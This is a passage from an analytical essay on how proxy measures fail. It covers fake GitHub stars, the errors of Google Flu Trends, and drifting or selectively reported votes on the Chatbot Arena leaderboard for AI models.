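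The tool flagged 6.0 million stars across 26,254 projects. A flagged star doesn't prove that the developer bought it, because the sellers' accounts also seem to star popular projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only projects that had at least one spike in flagged stars and for which flagged stars exceeded a tenth of the total. A spike was a month in which a project received more than 50 flagged stars and they made up more than half of its new stars. This left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million flagged stars.

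The researchers could not check directly whether a star was fake without private data such as IP addresses, so they tested the tool on a known malware campaign, where it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. They also found that 90% of the flagged projects had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This is strong evidence that most of the flagged projects were not ordinary software, but a project can disappear for reasons other than fake stars, such as malware or copyright violations.

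A real attention shock could also produce the low-activity signature. A news story might bring people who open an account, star one project and never return. Only 14% of all the projects with this signature had disappeared, which suggests many false alarms. Among those that the researchers' spike filter kept, the figure was 79%. The filter evidently removed most innocent projects, but it might keep a small one that suddenly became famous, because real fame also causes a spike.

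Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024, and in July they involved about 17% of the projects that received at least 50 stars. Programmers had relied on stars for years by then, so that reliance alone can't explain the timing. The names of the deleted projects suggest that most were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Their publishers fit the model of Campbell's law well, since they profit when people install the software, whether or not GitHub rewards stars.

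### Do bought stars change what people do?

Fake stars corrupt the indicator, as Campbell's first claim predicts, but it is harder to show that they also distort the choice of software. Hao He and colleagues estimated how fake stars in one month relate to real stars later. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a small negative effect. The first-month effect of real stars on later real stars was about five times as large, and it stayed positive.

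These are correlations, and the fake stars may not cause the short-term gain. A developer who buys stars may well publicise the project in the same month. The publicity would then bring the real visitors, and the gain would fade as attention moved on. The researchers point out that an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and attract fewer real ones.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment in 2023. They randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed Python packages to receive stars from people they knew, and also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these. The median package in the control group had no stars, compared with 20 for packages given stars only by acquaintances and 69 for those that also had bought stars. The researchers detected no effect on downloads over the following months, on contributions to the projects or on further stars from real users.

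In a second experiment, they used a script to add 100 downloads to each of 4,823 packages. Four months later, the median package in this group had only about 72 to 75 more downloads than the median control package, so the higher count had not attracted more people.

For small numbers of manufactured stars, then, the evidence supports Campbell's first claim much better than his second. The experiments can't rule out an effect from the thousands of stars that a commercial campaign might buy, and even one company that installs malware could suffer serious harm. Shen and colleagues warn that AI coding agents may choose packages with less scrutiny than human programmers do, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether developers neglect their code to chase stars, which would be closer to the distorted police work in Campbell's example.

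### Exogenous to whom?

The planned launch is the hardest case to classify. A programmer comparing two tools does not control when either appeared on Hacker News, so a well-timed launch affects the comparison in the same way as a lucky mention by a stranger. But the burst of attention was not an outside event for the developer who chose the hour. The term "exogenous" therefore makes sense only relative to a specified person or system.

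Researchers draw this boundary in different places. Fang and colleagues call social media exogenous to GitHub projects, even though some of the tweets came from the projects' own contributors. Maldeniya and colleagues use the term for shocks from the Trending page, which come from outside the project team but are produced by GitHub itself. The table applies the question to each source of stars, with entries inferred from how each source works.

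| Source of stars | Outside the control of someone choosing software? | Outside the developer's control? | Outside GitHub's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's tweet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub's Trending page | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A timed launch on Hacker News | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stars that the developer buys | Yes | No | Partly, since GitHub can remove them |
| Fake stars that a seller adds as camouflage | Yes | Yes | Partly, since GitHub can remove them |

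A timed launch and a purchase look almost the same in this table, so control alone doesn't explain why only the purchase seems like cheating. A better explanation is that a launch brings real visitors, who may decide not to star the project. Suppose 2,000 people visit one tool's page and 5% star it, while 10,000 visit another's and 2% star it. The second tool gets 200 stars and the first gets 100, even though the first impressed a larger share of its visitors. Someone who knew the visitor counts could correct for this, but GitHub doesn't readily show them. Bought stars don't reflect visitors' judgments at all, so knowing the visitor counts wouldn't make them informative.

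The developer's motive matters too. If GitHub hid all star counts, many developers would still launch on Hacker News to find users and get feedback, but they would have little reason to buy stars. A launch therefore puts pressure on the proxy only to the extent that the developer plans it to gain stars. Campbell's law applies fully to buying stars, to varying degrees to a launch, and not at all to a stranger's tweet.

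### Does all attention come from someone optimising?

Hardly any public attention is purely accidental. Newspapers choose stories that people will read, and Hacker News ranks links by votes, age and comments. If optimisation by media and platforms shapes nearly all attention, then perhaps every attention shock is really optimisation pressure, which might seem to undermine the distinction between the two.

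The relevant test is whether the sources of attention optimise for GitHub stars in particular. A newspaper that wants readers has no stake in a project's star count, and Hacker News can put a project with ten stars on its front page if enough people vote for the link. Such attention may add large errors to the star count, but the process that directs it doesn't select for high counts.

The Trending page is different because GitHub uses stars, among other data, to choose which projects appear there. Like a bestseller list, the page therefore puts optimisation pressure on the proxy, even if GitHub only wants to help people find good software. It also gives buyers of fake stars a place to aim for, though few seem to reach it. Of the 18,617 projects suspected of having fake stars, He and colleagues found only 78 in an archive of the page covering five programming languages.

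The reply is weaker when success on one platform reliably brings success on another. In Kraishan's data, a post's score on Hacker News was the strongest predictor of how many stars the project would gain. A developer who wants stars can therefore write a post to win votes, and those votes will help raise the star count even though nobody who runs Hacker News cares about stars. The pressure then comes from the developer. If a stranger had written the same post out of enthusiasm, it could have drawn the same crowd without that pressure. Matching account names, as Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues did, can identify some developers who post their own work, but not why they do it.

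## Did media attention break Google Flu Trends?

Hardly anyone gains from a rise in flu searches, so they are a better case than GitHub for studying the effect of attention alone. From 2008 to 2015, Google ran Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was. The estimates were badly wrong more than once. Google blamed news coverage, while outside researchers thought Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause.

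### From searches to doctor visits

In the United States, doctors' practices report what share of their visits are for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, publishes the results one to two weeks later. Google wanted to estimate the same share within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, took the 50 million most common search queries in the country and worked out what fraction of all searches each one made up every week. They then tested each query separately to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. Adding together the 45 best queries gave the most accurate predictions. One equation linked their combined share of searches, *Q*, to the share of doctor visits, *P*:

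$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon.$$

Here logit(*P*) is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), and ε is error. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,152 data points, one per region for each of 128 weeks. For 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

The goal, *G*, is therefore the share of doctor visits, which is only a proxy for how many people have flu. The equation doesn't account for who is searching. If β₁ is 1 and both shares are small, doubling flu searches roughly doubles the estimate, even if all the extra searches come from worried healthy people. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic could inflate the estimates this way, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could also cause a false alarm.

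### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

Swine flu spread in the United States in spring 2009, outside the usual season, and the model's estimates barely rose. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the size of an epidemic by how far visits for flu-like illness rose above their seasonal baseline. By this measure, the model's estimate of the first wave was 3% of the official figure.

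Google launched a new version with about 160 queries that September. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, compared with an official figure of 4.52%. Google's estimate of the epidemic's size over that whole winter was 2.68 times the CDC's. Although too high, the weekly estimates still rose and fell largely in step with the official figures, explaining 90% of their variation.

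Google Flu Trends' estimates were too low in 2009 despite enormous coverage of swine flu, which doesn't fit a simple explanation that news inflates the estimates. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found that people had searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Queries about complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's search volume. Queries containing the word "flu" rose from 2% of search volume in the original model to 38% in the new version. This probably left the new version much more exposed to news about flu, although Cook and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

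### The case for and against the news

Google attributed its error in the winter of 2012–13 to worried people reacting to heightened media coverage. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that coverage had affected searches before. When the New York Times reported on the launch in 2008, it printed one of the model's queries, and searches for that query rose immediately. Google had built detectors to remove such spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but they missed a surge that lasted a whole season. According to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, Google saw more flu-related searches in the United States in early 2013 than ever before.

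Evidence from Twitter supports this explanation, and changes to Google's search engine can't account for that evidence. *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) compared two ways of counting tweets during the same winter. A count of tweets containing flu keywords had a correlation of 0.75 with the CDC's figures, while a count of only tweets that seemed to report an infection had a correlation of 0.93. The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on 3 December, when news outlets ran stories about a flu epidemic around 1 January, and after a press conference about bird flu in April. The infection count rose slightly or not at all at those times.

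Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, called the evidence for Google's explanation "tenuous". In the first week of 2012, a year before the alleged media panic, the estimate was already 64.7% too high. Few people noticed because there was little flu at the time, which kept the error small in percentage points. Google's chart comparing its errors with the volume of news covers 2004 to 2013, but the news data seem to start only in 2010, so they leave out the panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, during which the model performed fairly well.

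Earlier panics are weaker evidence against Google's explanation than they seem, because Google fitted the 2009 version to data that covered both the bird flu panic and the first wave of swine flu, as Cook and colleagues explain. A query that had surged with the news but not with illness would have fitted badly and been less likely to be selected. The main wave of swine flu in autumn 2009 is a fairer test, because the new version was running live by then. Its estimates followed the official figures closely and were somewhat too low, which counts against Google's explanation.

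The critics instead suspected Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. In Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer explains that someone who searches for "flu symptoms" might see a prompt to search for "flu vaccines", so flu-related searches can multiply without a rise in flu cases. The critics also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors. The new features might prompt such searches, but people worried by the news might also make them.

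### When the errors grew

If news coverage caused the error, the error should grow and shrink within weeks as coverage does. If a new search feature caused it, the error should begin when the feature arrives and persist. Each flu search should also lead to roughly the same number of extra searches, whatever is in the news.

Copeland and colleagues give weekly figures for the worst period, which are the basis for the percentage errors below. They also retrained the old model on data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the same weeks.

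| Week starting | Official figure | Flu Trends | Error | Retrained model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | +30% | 6.17% | +2% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | +85% | 6.38% | +37% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | +133% | 7.62% | +76% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | +134% | 8.21% | +82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | +123% | 7.44% | +76% |

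The official figure had already fallen from its peak while Google's estimate kept rising for three weeks. A feature introduced in 2011 can't easily explain an error that grew from 30% to 134% in that time. Christmas may distort the first row, since people put off routine appointments, which raises flu's share of visits, but the error also grew a lot after that week. The growth is consistent with an effect from the news stories that appeared around 1 January. Butler (2013), in *When Google got flu wrong*, mentions New York State's declaration of a public-health emergency as a possible influence, but the declaration came on 12 January, at the end of a week in which the estimate was already above 10%.

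Retraining should remove part of the error caused by any lasting change in how people search, because the newer data would already reflect that change. In the week of 13 January, retraining removed 2.4 of the 6.0 percentage points of error, so most of the error seems to have been new that winter. This division is only approximate, because a change that began in 2011 would affect only the last part of the training data, and retraining would not remove all the error it caused.

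Errors across several seasons also suggest a special cause in 2012–13. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) reports average squared errors that correspond to a typical error of 0.7 percentage points in 2010–11, 0.6 in 2011–12 and 2.4 in 2012–13. So news attention is probably the main cause of the January surge, but it is unlikely to have caused two years of estimates that were nearly always too high.

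Google's records could have settled more of this question, since they would presumably show which searches people typed and which they made by clicking a suggestion. If Google introduced a feature to some users before others, comparing the two groups would reveal its effect. A surge caused by news should also have appeared on rival search engines. But Google kept its list of queries secret, partly because it expected publication to skew the model, so outsiders could not run these tests. It also changed the model before the next winter, so nobody could see whether the old version would have recovered once the news had passed.

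### A detector of winter

Overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its data, may explain some of the errors without any change in attention or in the search engine. If the 1,152 data points were independent, the best match among 50 million random series would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. But the points came from just four winters, in regions where flu rises and falls at similar times. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent points, an illustrative guess, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.9.

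Google's selection was better than random. All 45 chosen queries seemed related to flu, while 19 of the next 55 did not, including some about high-school basketball, which is popular during the flu season. But a query about a real illness can also be selected because searches for it rise in the same season. Lazer told Live Science that the system was "part flu detector, and part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an epidemic in spring.

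In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) used Google's query data to rebuild the model. In the 21 weeks from December 2011 when its estimates were far too high, the query "rsv", the name of a different respiratory virus, contributed an average of 24.5% of the signal, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms". This is the most direct evidence about that winter's errors, and it points more to poorly chosen queries than to news about flu. However, the rebuilt model used 66 queries and was not identical to the live service.

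A different statistical method, which gave each query its own weight, did much better in those weeks and ignored the rebuilt model's five most influential queries. In Google's tests, this method estimated 5.82% for the week of 13 January 2013, much closer to the official 4.52%. The harm from a surge in searches therefore depends heavily on the model.

The most accurate search-based model that Lampos and colleagues tested drew 62.3% of its signal in 2012–13 from a group of queries about basketball injuries. Relying on these queries probably made the model less sensitive to alarming news about flu, but they would not help it detect an out-of-season epidemic, such as one in May.

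### Changes by the provider and manipulation by users

The critics distinguished *blue team* dynamics, in which the provider changes its service for business reasons, from *red team* dynamics, in which users manipulate the data for their own ends. Political campaigns, for example, tried to make their candidates trend on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching it. The critics saw no sign of red-team manipulation in Google Flu Trends, but they warned that such data become more tempting to manipulate as monitoring improves, which is close to Campbell's law.

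Blue-team changes, which a company makes to its own service, are a further cause of proxy failure, separate from both attention and pressure on the proxy. Suppose 100 people with flu each search once. Google then introduces suggested searches, and 65 of those people click on one, bringing the total to 165 searches. The flu estimate rises by about 65%, although the same people are searching for the same reason and no newspaper has mentioned flu. The error is a side effect of Google's engineers optimising something else, perhaps usefulness or advertising revenue, as they had no reason to want a higher flu estimate.

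The change therefore doesn't count as a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. It resembles causal Goodhart, since an intervention altered the relation between searches and illness, but nobody intervened to influence either one. It also isn't performative drift, because the flu estimates did not prompt it. The change came from outside the flu model but from within Google, which ran both the model and the search engine.

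### Correcting the estimates without knowing the cause

The errors were fairly easy to reduce because they persisted from week to week. Lazer and colleagues combined Google's current estimate, $M_t$, with official figures from at least two weeks earlier. In simplified form,

$$\text{estimate}_t = a + b\,M_t + c\,G_{t-2} + d\,(M_{t-2} - G_{t-2}).$$

The last term uses the error from two weeks ago, so the model can lower its estimate if Google's recent estimates were too high. The full version also includes the error from three weeks ago and adjusts for the time of year.

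In the critics' tests on weeks not used to fit the models, Google Flu Trends had an average absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only weeks-old official figures and the time of year had a smaller error, 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data still contained useful information even though the published estimates were poor.

*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar benefit from a model that kept updating the relation between flu levels and Google's estimates. Adding those estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much recent data the model used.

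Kandula and Shaman point out that the comparison with official data was somewhat unfair to Google, because the CDC revises its figures for weeks and the critics used the final versions. But even with the figures available at the time, they found that a correction based on the previous three weeks reduced the average squared error in 2012–13 from 5.75 to 0.62.

The success of these corrections doesn't favour either explanation. A new search feature and a season-long media panic would both cause errors that last for weeks, which the method can correct. It couldn't correct for a news spike of a few days, which would end before the official figures arrived.

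Google changed its model for the 2013–14 season, partly to dampen the effect of news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks and about 30% too high at the peak. Google later added CDC data to the model, as Medical Economics reported, but Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not a marked improvement.

### News and health searches since 2020

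The COVID-19 pandemic provided a clearer test of how news affects searches. On 16 March 2020, a German newspaper published an interview in which a virologist said the disease could cause loss of smell and taste, and media around the world repeated the claim. In *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020) studied searches for these symptoms in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches for loss of smell began to rise in the week of the interview or the week after, even though the countries were at different stages of the epidemic.

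Before the interview, such searches correlated with daily new cases at 0.80 in Italy and 0.74 in the United Kingdom, but hardly at all in Germany or the United States. The searches seem to have reflected illness in some countries until the news gave people everywhere another reason to search. Some of the later searches may also have come from patients who had just learned what their symptom meant.

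A correlation between searches and case numbers does not rule out an effect of news. *Online behavioural patterns for Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the United Kingdom* (Walker and Sulyok, 2020) found that searches for "coronavirus" followed the number of confirmed cases and also seemed to peak with events reported in the media.

Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026), in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, used American data from 2019 to 2022 to estimate the effect of news coverage on searches for three drugs. On days when people in a state searched for a drug at all, a standard unit of extra news coverage was associated with 21.3% more searches that day for hydroxychloroquine, 18.3% for ivermectin and 12.8% for remdesivir.

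Ricotta and colleagues conclude that news influenced searches more than searches influenced news. Their figures support this for remdesivir, but less clearly for the other two drugs. The association from searches to news was about 16% for ivermectin and 30.4% for hydroxychloroquine, and the latter is larger than the effect they emphasise. An event such as a politician's endorsement could also have increased both news coverage and searches on the same day.

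The search engine has since changed far more than it did in 2011. Ricotta and colleagues cite a finding that AI answered 1% of searches related to COVID-19 in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. People who get a full answer straight away may not search again, so search counts could fall even if just as many people are ill or worried.

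## Do votes on AI models drift when nobody is gaming them?

The amount of flu changed from week to week, so a rise in searches could mean more illness or a change in how people searched. But an AI model can stay exactly the same for more than a year, and if people judge it differently later, something other than the model has changed. Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare AI models, has collected millions of these judgments since 2023.

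### How the site turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site has picked, labelled only A and B. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations should have little influence on it.

A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. It infers each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and from the strength of its opponents. A model whose score is Δ points above its opponent's should win a share

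$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of their contests, with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

These scores are relative, so they could stay the same even if every model became twice as useful. Only the "both are bad" vote measures the answers against the visitor's own idea of what is acceptable, so it is the natural place to look for a change in standards.

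### The same models, harsher verdicts

Users often complain that an AI model has got worse, and sometimes they are right. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, behaved differently in June 2023 than it had in March. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested another possibility, that the people judging had changed.

The researchers used the site's public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of frozen models. A frozen model was either a dated version that its maker offered as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or a model with fixed, public weights. They compared each of the 2,231 pairs with itself over time, so the arrival of better or worse models could not affect the result.

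For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In a simple count of the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose for every pair, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024. The typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the long-run trend comes from many overlapping pairs. Among the few pairs that people judged for at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

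Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

For a fixed pair, this can happen more often because *r* has risen or because voters notice more flaws in the same answers. Both are changes in the voter, and we cannot distinguish them using the votes. The answers may also really be worse, for instance if people now ask harder questions.

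If the quality of the better answer is normally distributed, the threshold *r* only has to rise by about 0.29 standard deviations to take the share of rejections from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while ties hardly changed. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The margin of error allows for a change of at most 1.9 points either way over the period, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points and then recovered about half of the loss, but those months had few votes, mostly on a small set of early models.

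The threshold model alone doesn't predict this stability, because the contests voters now reject might have been ones the stronger model usually won. Chen and colleagues explain the stability with research on judgment. Choosing between two answers on the same screen doesn't require a remembered standard, so a change in that standard should have little effect on the choice.

The drift therefore resembles a uniform attention shock, which leaves the ranking intact, but it could still affect the scores. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. Under that rule, its lead shrinks from 82 points to 65, even though nobody's preference between the two models changed.

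Across all the models on the site, AI improved but voters became harsher, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The raw rejection rate therefore showed no progress in AI.

### Were the questions, the models or the website to blame?

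The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether something other than the voters could explain the trend. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" votes (points a month) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
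| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between edits to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The most plausible rival explanation is that questions got harder, since people may ask for more as they learn what AI can do. The log contains no text, but LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, had used a language model to label every prompt for features such as complexity and domain knowledge, following the same written criteria throughout. Adjusting for these labels barely changed the trend.

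The labels are crude, though, and all the recorded features of the prompts explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Under a standard assumption, unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. If instead a full description of the prompts could explain a tenth of the variation, unrecorded features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much. The most direct check is to follow identical prompts over time. For prompts that many people submitted, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes to rule out zero.

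A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked kept a stable answer length. The rise in rejections was smaller for pairs of these models, but voters also rejected those pairs less often to begin with. Relative to the average, the monthly increase was about a tenth in both cases.

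LMSYS edited the voting page 56 times during the period. The trend continued between edits, and on average rejections jumped by no more at the eleven largest edits than at arbitrary dates.

### Old voters and new ones

The same voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher over time, whereas a prizewinning book's ratings may fall because new readers have different tastes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter comparison, of the same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart, showed a rise of 2.30 points, though from only 11,642 votes. Inconsistency alone, of the kind Keswani and colleagues found, would not push verdicts steadily in one direction.

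Newcomers also became harsher. By August 2024, a person's first vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. These people had not voted on the site before, so they seem to have arrived with a higher standard.

The log identifies voters by internet address, so both results are less exact than they seem. Several people in an office or household can share an address, and a regular voter whose address changes looks like a newcomer. Some of the harshness attributed to newcomers may therefore come from experienced voters.

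Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI model against all the AI they have used, so a model that doesn't change looks worse as its rivals improve. The effect is evidently slow, since meeting a strong model in one contest did not make a voter harsher in the next. But the average strength of models on the site rose almost steadily over time, so the data cannot separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over the same months, such as people's use of AI at work.

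The votes drifted without gaming. Nobody could retrain the frozen models, and of the 18 with the most votes over at least four months, 17 received significantly more rejections over time, a result that anyone gaming the votes would be unlikely to aim for. Competition between AI companies may have raised people's standards, but it put no pressure on the votes for old models. The change was also gradual and occurred within the same voters, not just through the arrival of different ones, so it wasn't caused by an attention shock.

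Whether the votes became less accurate depends on the goal, *G*. If *G* is the quality of an answer by a fixed standard, a rejection in 2024 overstated how bad the answer was, relative to a rejection in 2023. If *G* is how well the answer meets people's current needs, the harsher votes may be right. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a measure for each goal.

### Correcting the votes with other models' votes

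The researchers used some models as *frozen references*, which are items known not to have changed that people judge again later. Any change in the verdicts therefore points to the judges or the conditions of judging. The drift affected nearly all frozen models in much the same way, so the researchers could estimate it from some and remove it from others.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's contests in March and 21% in June. Over the same months, rejections rise by 5 points in contests between other frozen models. Subtracting those 5 points from the June figure gives 16%, so only one point of the increase can be attributed to the model itself.

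Chen and colleagues did this for each of the 18 models, leaving out every pair that included that model. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still rose significantly and one fell significantly, so the correction worked well but not perfectly.

The evidence that the voters changed comes from the comparisons in the table. The success of subtracting the shared trend doesn't prove it, because harder prompts or a change to the website would also have affected most models at once, and the subtraction would have removed those effects too. Asking people to judge saved answers to the same prompts again would be a stricter test, because it would also keep the prompts fixed.

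### The nano-banana crowd

The log does contain one small surge in attention, on 7 August 2024, when traffic rose from about 5,808 votes a day to 7,511. The share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, and a new version of ChatGPT's model reached the site at the same time. The researchers did not report whether the jump came from newcomers or regulars, so it could reflect different voters, higher expectations or something else. Excluding that week, the overall trend is still 1.56 points a month.

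A much larger surge came in August 2025, when the site, by then called LMArena, was testing an unreleased Google image model under the codename "nano-banana". According to LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?*, the model drew more than 5 million votes to the site, over 2.5 million of them in its own contests. It finished 171 points ahead on the image-editing leaderboard, the largest lead in the site's history. That lead implies an expected score of about 73% against the runner-up.

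The crowd also affected leaderboards for tasks other than making images. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that people were asking for pictures in the vision section, where models answer questions about images, even though image output was not switched on there. Arena began filtering these requests out of the vision ranking on 2 September and out of the text ranking six days later. A vote between two text answers to a request for a picture is presumably a poor measure of how good either model is at its normal work.

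No study appears to have tested whether the newcomers changed any ranking. A test would require knowing which votes were theirs, and outsiders often can't tell. For instance, the Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) include the time, language and type of task but not the voter's identity.

The closest evidence comes from a clean-up of the text-to-image section in early 2026. Arena removed about 15% of prompts, many from people trying to use the section for something else, such as editing a photo they hadn't uploaded. The scores of strong models then rose and those of weak models fell, as would be expected if the votes on those prompts had been close to random. Suppose one model beats another in 75% of meaningful contests, a lead of 191 points. If 15% of all votes are random, it wins only 71% overall and its lead shrinks to 158 points, but the order of the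 two models stays the same.

By this reasoning, careless newcomers would have reduced nano-banana's lead. A crowd with particular tastes could have increased it, for example by bringing many photo-editing requests of a kind the model handled especially well. Arena seems to expect a wider audience to affect scores. In May 2026 it updated the score of another image model, gpt-image-2, to reflect its "full user base", but did not state how much the score had changed.

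### Picking the best of 27

Selective publication can distort the same leaderboard without any change in the voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. They counted 27 private Meta versions in March 2025 alone, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

If all the versions are equally good, the one with the highest score was the luckiest with its votes. The table shows the expected gain if errors are independent and normally distributed, in standard errors and in points, for two plausible sizes of the standard error.

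| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain (standard errors) | Gain if the standard error is 5 points | Gain if it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

So the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would seem about two standard errors better than it is. The 11-point column matches an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. As the site's operators pointed out, a 17-point gap is ordinary chance, but someone who can choose which copy to publish can benefit by picking the higher-scoring one.

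Arena's operators rejected most of the criticism. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the table if the standard error is about 5 points. They also objected to the claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection is sound, because Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. For normally distributed scores, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

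Arena added that the luck disappears as new votes come in. This happens gradually if the old votes still count. With 3,000 lucky votes and 2,000 new ones, a 10-point advantage would shrink to 6.

Real versions of a model are rarely identical, which helps Arena's case. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 5. The best of 27 will then score about 22 points above the average version, and about 18 of those points will be real, so most of the company's gain comes from choosing a version that voters prefer. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

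Much of the disagreement is therefore about the goal. If *G* is what the site's voters prefer, picking a favourite from many versions mostly works, but if it is usefulness in general, this method may favour versions that suit these voters and their habits. Singh and colleagues found that adding data from the site to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

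Meta's case also involved training for votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was an experimental version customised for human preference. People who saw the score and downloaded the public model got a different version.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million were enough to significantly change the top of the ranking.

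Unlike rising standards, these problems favour particular models, so subtracting a trend estimated from other models would not correct a lucky or manipulated score.

### How the site handles this in 2026

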